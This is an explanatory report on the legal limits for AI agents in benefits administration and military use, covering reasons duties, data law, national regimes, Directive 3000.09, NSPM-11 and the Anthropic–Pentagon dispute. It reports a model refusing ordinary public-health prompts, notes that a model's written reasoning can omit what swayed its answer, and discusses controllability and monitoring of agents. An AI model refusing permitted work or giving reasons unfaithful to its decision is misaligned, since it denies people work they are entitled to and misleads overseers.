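The duty to give reasons requires telling people enough to understand why they lost and to judge whether to challenge the decision. English common law imposes no general duty to do this, though statutes impose one for many benefit decisions. American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and won't accept better ones that its lawyers think of later. Language models complicate this because they can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome, even if those reasons played no part in the decision.

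Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published an addendum on agentic AI in June 2026 that deals with explanations partly by having agencies record the model's reasoning. It suggests prompting the model to think step by step and keeping the output as documentation. This record helps an investigator, but a model's written reasoning can omit what actually swayed its answer, so a ministry shouldn't send it to a claimant as the statement of reasons. An official who has read the evidence can give a true statement of reasons because the reasons are their own.

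### Data, records and responsibility

Data protection law in Europe and many countries elsewhere limits the use of personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected it, or a compatible one. Ordinary software reads the fields its programmer chose, but an agent with a search tool may retrieve any record that seems helpful, such as a hospital letter. The ministry therefore has to check the legal basis for everything the agent can reach, including records it may never open.

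A ministry sometimes needs sensitive data to comply with the law. If it may not hold data on ethnicity, for example, it can't easily tell whether an agent disproportionately flags people from one ethnic group as suspicious. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, extended a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. That basis had covered only the suppliers of high-risk systems, and it now also covers the organisations that use them, where the processing is strictly necessary. Such a test would have been useful to the Dutch tax administration. The legal basis doesn't allow the agent itself to consult anyone's ethnicity while it works on a claim.

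The rules on records conflict. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which US agencies received in August 2026, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Material becomes a record when the agency uses it in certain ways, such as relying on it in a decision or circulating it. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once the next version exists. All five common uses that the National Archives list involve a person asking for something, such as a summary or a first draft. But an agent's run consists almost entirely of intermediate steps, and an agency could read the guidance as permission to delete them once an official has signed the result. The DTA, by contrast, wants agencies to capture whatever they need for record-keeping, including the prompts that agents write themselves and the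 inputs and outputs at each step. This rule is safer for benefits decisions, because a claimant who appeals six months later may need to show that the agent never opened the payslip that proved their case.

The DTA requires agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's behaviour and decisions, even when the agent decides alone over many steps. The ministry needs to name both the official who takes each decision and the person who accepted the risk of running the agent. Naming only a caseworker who signs hundreds of drafts a week gives the ministry someone to blame but doesn't protect the claimant any better.

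### The main regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Whom it binds | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, except for AI in national security systems | In force since April 2025, with risk practices due by 3 April 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Public and private bodies in the EU that handle personal data | In force since 2018; the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 |
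| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kinds of body in the UK | In force since February 2026, in place of the old Article 22 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users, including public bodies | Due on 2 December 2027 for benefits systems, with a longer period for some older ones |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | Revised in June 2025, with a year for older systems to adapt |
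| Australia's agentic AI addendum | Commonwealth agencies | Published on 4 June 2026 |

**The United States.** Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the "principal basis" test that decides which uses are high-impact. It presumes that the test covers AI used to decide applications for critical benefits, continued eligibility, fraud or penalties. An agency that disagrees has to document why. For high-impact uses, agencies must:

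- test the system before use and monitor it afterwards;
- write an impact assessment, which someone uninvolved in the development reviews;
- train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight;
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant can't sue over a missing impact assessment and has to rely on due process or statute. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would not have counted as AI, though an agent built on a language model does.

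Compliance by the April deadline was patchy. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers answers and updated inventories from some of the 28 agencies that FedScoop contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses in service and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy relabelled its two high-impact uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

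OMB's list of memoranda shows no replacement for M-25-21 through the end of June 2026. In late August, the Office of Personnel Management still treated it as the controlling policy when explaining how to apply its test for high-impact AI to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) interprets the test to mean that AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and that review justifies the decision. If officials in practice just approve the output, the use remains high-impact regardless of the process on paper.

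That is a sensible test for whether a human has really decided, but it works less well as grounds for skipping the safeguards. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, like Friedler, finds it too narrow for that purpose. Using the test this way also lets an agency that says its officials review carefully skip the testing and monitoring that might have shown whether they do. The Agriculture Department, whose staff cuts Will reported, would find it hard to claim that its officials review carefully.

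Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A ministry can still automate such a decision if national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Having an official make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the article. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. An agent's draft could be one too if officials nearly always follow it. The Commission has proposed rewording the article, so a ministry should check the text in force on the day it deploys its agent.

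The UK loosened its version of the rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, as long as they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The older, much stricter rules still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, including the health data in many benefit claims. The Act does not change the law on delegation or fettered discretion, so a British ministry can comply with data protection law and still lack the power to automate a decision.

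The EU AI Act is mainly a law about products, but Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, reads it as also governing public bodies' use of AI. It classes as high-risk any system that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, because claimants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority (Recital 58). Public bodies that use such a system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it, have competent staff oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants about it. A claimant can then ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

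The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The substance of the duties is otherwise unchanged, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. An agent may soon lose its exemption, because suppliers replace their models every few months and swapping the model inside an agent could well count as a significant design change.

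The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, place two kinds of benefits tool outside the high-risk category. One suggests suitable support services and pre-fills the applications, and the other only recommends which office should assess a claim. The Act also exempts some systems that do purely preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people. An agent that judges a claimant's statements against their income records probably profiles people in this sense.

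The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption much narrower. A defence ministry that used a benefits agent for veterans' pensions would probably fall under the Act, and so would a police force that borrowed an intelligence service's agent for ordinary crime. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, so the boundary will stay uncertain until courts rule on it.

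**Canada.** The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that help an official decide as well as those that decide alone, so a department can't avoid it by calling an agent's output a draft. The department must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. The system may decide by itself at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Higher levels also require stricter peer review and fuller explanations. Departments score themselves, which is a weakness, but the design is better for agents than the American one because involving a human changes the safeguards without removing them.

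**Australia.** The addendum is the only one of the six written for AI agents. Its criteria set out what agencies "must" do, including providing human review at key stages and a way for staff to intervene before irreversible or high-risk actions. The DTA also describes it as guidance and best practice, and it can't give agencies powers they lack under statute. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information.

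### The benefits agent's legal limits

The benefits agent may draft the decisions that its ministry's directive reserves for an authorised official, but the official must read the evidence and record a conclusion in their own words. Requests for evidence need a separate check, because demanding documents from a citizen is itself a use of legal power. The ministry's lawyers find that the statute gives this power to officials, so the delegation policy's approval step for letters is a legal requirement, and the ministry can't drop it just because the agent has performed well.

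Because of Robodebt and MiDAS, the lawyers add two rules to the claimant's right to see the evidence and reply. The agent may never estimate missing income figures or treat silence as an admission. If the deadline passes without a reply, the agent sends the file to an official, who checks whether the letter arrived.

The agent may not use medical records that the ministry holds for another purpose. If a claimant writes that she missed the deadline because she was in hospital in March, the agent may pass that information to the official, because she put it in the claim file herself and ignoring it would be unfair. The agent may not look for the hospital record to check this. The ministry keeps the log of each run until the time for an appeal has passed, and names the official who took the decision and the manager who is accountable for the agent.

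Under the American rules, the ministry would have to presume that this agent is high-impact. It might try to rebut this by citing its officials' review, but the three officials would have little more than three minutes for each of the 2,000 weekly drafts, too little to read a claim file independently. In the EU, the ministry should plan for the high-risk duties now because the agent evaluates eligibility. In Canada, the agent would probably fall into one of the upper two levels, since the loss of a family's income is hard to reverse, and a human would have to make the final decision there too.

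## Finding the legal limits on military and intelligence agents

Lawyers for the supply agent have to consult different sources from lawyers for the benefits agent. The limits on a military agent come from treaties, statutes on secrecy and surveillance, government directives and a commander's orders. A lower rule can only add restrictions to a higher one, so an order may forbid a lawful strike but can't authorise an unlawful one.

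### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds every party to a war. The fullest statement of its rules on attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never joined the Protocol but accepts its main rules as binding custom. Three of these rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Precautions require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

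These treaty duties apply to people, not to agents. A commander who accepts an agent's target recommendation is as responsible as before. But the agent changes what the commander knows, and commanders are legally judged on the information they had and could feasibly have obtained.

The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether the person is one. A language model told to complete a target file may instead enter a plausible guess about the person's status.

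The data can also be wrong before the agent reads it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran because reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that campaign. This does not show that a model proposed the school as a target. But an agent that reads an old label will repeat it in a fluent summary, so anyone verifying a target has to check the source and age of the agent's information.

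Software can estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people live nearby, but the commander must still judge whether the harm is excessive. The Protocol also requires an attacker to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several would give a similar military advantage. Britain has joined the Protocol, so an agent that ranks targets by military value alone gives a British commander a list in the wrong order.

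### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. American policy has required similar reviews since the 1970s. Reviewers examine what the weapon does and how the military intends to use it.

States disagree about whether software that proposes targets is a means or method of warfare, and so whether it needs a legal review. It falls between a rifle, which clearly needs one, and a spreadsheet of tyre stocks, which doesn't. A cautious force reviews it anyway, because its errors can decide who gets attacked. The review also goes out of date quickly. A rifle behaves the same way for decades, but the model inside an agent may change several times a year, and a lawyer who approved the old model knows little about the new one.

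### Intelligence law, secrecy and rules of engagement

Intelligence law applies from an agent's first query. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the intelligence agencies collect communications in bulk under a warrant, but they generally need a further warrant to select the content of messages from someone in the British Islands for examination. In the United States, procedures approved by the Attorney General limit what intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans. An agent asked to "find everyone connected to this shipment" may run 200 searches, some of them on citizens, without anybody deciding that each one was justified. Legislators also wrote these laws with human readers in mind, so lawyers have to decide whether a model that scans a thousand messages to find one has examined all of them.

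Secrecy rules require a clearance and a need to know for access to classified information. Under the American order on classification, items that are unclassified individually can also become classified together if the combination reveals something the individual items do not, which matters for agents because most of their work is combining items.

Rules of engagement come lower in authority but are often the strictest limit on a given day. They might require a general's approval for any strike near a town, or rule out a class of lawful targets for diplomatic reasons. A commander can change them overnight, so an agent working from yesterday's rules can propose a breach even if its reasoning is sound.

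| Layer | Does it reach an agent that only recommends? |
|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Through the people who plan or decide on its advice |
| Legal review of weapons | Disputed for targeting tools; no for ordinary logistics tools |
| Intelligence and secrecy law | Yes, in full, because reading and sharing are enough |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Only if the agent is part of a weapon system |
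| Rules of engagement | Through the action it proposes |

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The department revised it in January 2023, mostly to clarify it, according to Lawfare.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends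 on the weapon and its surroundings.

The directive's 2023 text sets out how to get approval for a weapon that attacks without a further human decision, so it doesn't ban such weapons or require a human in the loop. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

For that approval, senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that it can complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. The weapon also needs a legal review and realistic testing. It must be tested again if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do some supervised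 systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023), which could not establish whether any weapon had ever gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the ambiguity of the key terms. With no public record of a review, outsiders can assess the written procedure but not how it is applied.

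The directive also has gaps that matter for agents. It doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes, so an agent that attacked an enemy's network would fall outside it. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and prioritise targets by itself, as long as an operator selects the target. The directive therefore covers targeting software inside a missile, but probably not the same software on a headquarters server with no weapon attached.

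### The January 2026 strategy and NSPM-11

By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 tells the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal requirements, including those on testing and security approval, but not statutory ones. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't reliably do what their users intend. One of its projects, Agent Network, is meant to use agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

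The 30-day rule is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09. Thirty days is little time to repeat realistic tests of a weapon with a new model inside it, and if the board waives the tests, legal reviewers lose evidence they would rely on. It isn't clear whether the board can override the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. When the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* examined the question, no frontier model was publicly known to be operating inside an American autonomous weapon, so for now the rule mostly affects agents that advise.

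President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems. It has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should prefer commercial or open-source technology from several suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission demands it.
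- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate lawfully. This pillar also restricts suppliers' power over deployed systems.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This standard is useful because an agent can fail it in ordinary ways, for instance if staff learn of a bad message only after it is sent. But the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

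NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The replacement, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, was due within 90 days, about 3 September. It should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as appropriate, so military agents could become subject to impact assessments and independent review. A classified annex and the updated Directive 3000.09 were due the same day. A strategy for managing AI risk and a set of standard testing methods were due about 3 October.

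It is unclear whether any of these documents has been published. The agencies only had to send the testing methods to White House officials for review by the deadline, and parts may stay classified, so they could have met the deadline without publishing anything. Failing to publish the new directive would be harder to excuse, because the 2023 version was public. Anyone who relies on the 2023 text needs to confirm that it is still in force. A military lawyer with access to classified policy may already know of limits that suppliers and legislators do not.

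Congress may settle some of this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would put the senior review into statute. Weapons would have to allow human intervention and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and NOTUS reports that it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That rule would cover agents that only advise. The draft would give the main testing duty to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement does not indicate which of these rules survived.

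### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon system

NSPM-11 reopened an argument about what Directive 3000.09 should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive's definition depends on who selects and engages targets, yet people still apply it to drones and missiles. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions. The Delta program combines sensor feeds, keeps drones out of each other's way and connects them to units that can strike. CSIS expects such software to choose targets and weapons by itself before long, and thinks rules covering only the drone would miss the software where the decision is made. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

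The proposal itself is sound. If a server picks a target and orders a drone to hit it, the drone's simplicity shouldn't exempt the server. But CSIS claims that the definition would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a far larger category. It would include an agent that ranks targets for an officer, even though that agent doesn't engage anything without further intervention, and an agent that sends fuel to an artillery brigade. Requiring senior review for both would overwhelm the reviewers, and CSIS would presumably dislike that result because it wants faster adoption.

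The evidence of urgency is also mixed. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements seem to concern the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous.

Just Security would keep the directive's categories and tighten them. It points out that the same machine can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a force uses it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The drone was therefore semi-autonomous because of a policy choice, which a later commander could reverse.

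The vaguest term is "specific target group", for which the directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. Agents make the problem worse, because an officer who clicks once to approve a recommended "group" could authorize dozens of attacks on vehicles that no person has looked at. Just Security also finds it unclear where agents that propose courses of action fall under the directive, and asks the Pentagon to clarify this.

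The advisers could cause harm even if nobody calls them weapons. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendation systems, as well as by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that it was designed to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is better founded for weapons than for office software that gradually acquires a targeting role.

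It would be better to separate the two requirements that now depend on the word "weapon". Software that can cause an attack if no human acts should count as a weapon system and go to senior review. Software that proposes targets should have to pass realistic tests and keep records of its sources whether or not it is called a weapon, as parts of the Senate draft would require. A decision is becoming urgent because the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

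### British rules, NATO policy and international talks

Britain avoids part of this dispute because its policy covers AI across defence, from back-office tools to weapons. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, applies over a system's whole life. Project teams have to assess ethical and legal risks before they build or buy, and each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase no more precise than the American one. But a British supply agent would need a risk assessment even if it had nothing to do with weapons, while whether an American one needed an assessment would depend on the governance policy that replaces the rescinded guidance.

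NATO's policy is looser. Its members agreed on six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each ally applies them through its own law. They already apply to a version of Maven, the American targeting and intelligence software, which NATO bought in 2025.

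In a coalition headquarters, the strictest national rule often determines what staff can do together. British officers who help plan an attack are still bound by Britain's treaty obligations, even when the AI agent is American.

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The UN had aimed for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments to act when they met in Geneva in March. By July, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress and missed their core goals, partly because states couldn't agree on a definition. A treaty on these weapons might not cover advisory agents. In February 2026,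 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain supported a broader declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A lawyer can't derive a limit for an agent from either remark. "Involved" could mean choosing every target or approving a plan once, and neither government has explained how it would check the other. The two countries were more specific in 2024, when both affirmed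 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The supply agent's legal limits

Moving fuel is not an attack, so the rules on choosing targets don't apply to the supply agent as it stands, but other parts of the law of armed conflict do. Medical vehicles have special protection, which they can lose if a force uses them to carry ammunition. An agent looking for spare capacity might well propose loading ammunition onto a half-empty ambulance convoy heading the right way. Forces must also avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, so a proposal to store fuel beside a housing estate needs a legal check even if it shortens every route. The lawyers add both rules to the order about adequate medical supplies.

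Secrecy law takes up more of their time. Each brigade's fuel report may have a low classification, but the agent's table combining the reports shows where the force can and can't move, so the headquarters treats every combined table as secret until a trained official decides otherwise. The agent needs no weapons review, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it. If the headquarters is American, NSPM-11 does cover the agent, so staff must be able to watch its work and correct it.

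Suppose the commander then asks which enemy fuel depots the force should hit to stop an advance. The agent is well suited to this question because it can already analyse routes, stocks and shortages. But the supplier's contract forbids using it to select targets, so the headquarters needs new terms before it can use the agent this way. Most of the legal answers also change, even if the supplier agrees to new terms.

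If an enemy depot may also supply a civilian hospital, the agent has to cite the source of that information and its date, and flag any doubt instead of resolving it itself. Its ranking has to include expected civilian harm. It needs the current rules of engagement, and intelligence lawyers have to approve the reports it may search. A British headquarters should obtain an Article 36 legal review before using the agent in an operation.

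The agent probably stays outside the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 while officers read its list and issue a separate order for each strike. If approving an item sends it straight to a drone, the agent has arguably become part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the item is a group of vehicles and the drones pick among them on arrival, the headquarters may be operating an autonomous weapon without the required senior review. The lawyers therefore forbid any electronic link between the agent and a weapon, and require a new delegation policy and new tests before the agent answers any question about targets. They have to write these rules in advance because an officer could change the agent's role by typing a different request, with no change to the software.

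## Contracting for a model when its supplier sets usage rules

The rule that nobody may use the supply agent to select targets comes from a contract. A state can amend its own statutes and orders, but to change this rule it must get the consent of a private company or switch to another supplier. Most governments buy their models from a few firms, which publish usage policies that list what customers may not do. In 2026 a disagreement over two lines in one such policy led the US government to label an American company a national security risk.

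### How a usage policy takes effect

In its simplest form, a usage policy is a promise in a contract. If an officer breaks it, the software keeps working, and the supplier can't complain, sue or end the contract until it finds out. On a classified network, it may never find out. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users. Anthropic can't see what the military asks the model and has no technical means of enforcing its policy.

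A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are part of the model, so every copy has them and a new contract doesn't remove them. They are also imprecise, because they are based on the text of a request, with little information about who is asking. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to arrange suitable access.

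Filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. The filter on Claude Gov can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read.

Finally, the supplier may control access and updates. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can suspend the account at any time. It loses that power once a copy runs on the government's own network. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model, and that updating one means training a new model to replace it. But the supplier still decides how to train the next model and whether to deliver it, so a customer that falls out with its supplier keeps a working agent that gradually becomes outdated.

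### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's policy for these users was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in place.

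In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required similar "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded draft clauses by email until early March. Two episodes damaged the talks. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive commented to a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael took the comment as a challenge to that use. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

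On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

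The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, one specific to defence and one covering federal procurement generally. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so two courts heard the same dispute. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract.

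In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no hearing first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the defence statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. Lin added that the department could still choose another supplier.

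The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample support for seeing such a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped government users more than once, and the disagreement over the operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received adequate notice and an adequate chance to respond.

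Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The courts split partly because the statutes differed, but the judges also read the same events differently. Lin treated the refusals at the health agency as a fault in a commercial product that Anthropic worked to fix, while the majority in Washington took refusals as evidence that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's words point to other kinds of threat. The dissent seems closer to the ordinary sense of a law about sabotage, because a saboteur hides what he has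 done, while Anthropic put its limits in the contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

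Until then, both rulings stand. The department and its contractors may not use Claude in work for the department, but the ban on civilian agencies and on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic has no effect. The exclusion may have been incomplete even inside the department. Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### Who should decide what a lawful mission may use

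The department's best argument is that the people accountable for a mission should decide on lawful uses of the model. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut a budget, and a court martial can try an officer, but none of them chose Anthropic's board. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the secretary of war.

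The argument is also practical. As the drone swarm hunting scattered tanks shows, it can be unclear what a term such as "lethal autonomous warfare" covers, and an officer can't stop to ask a company's lawyers whether it applies to an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, emphasises this operational uncertainty. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority shared the worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

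Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, it said its training and testing showed that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake might kill the wrong people. Few people would call it a veto if a missile maker warned the air force that its missile didn't work in the cold, and the maker would be expected to give that warning.

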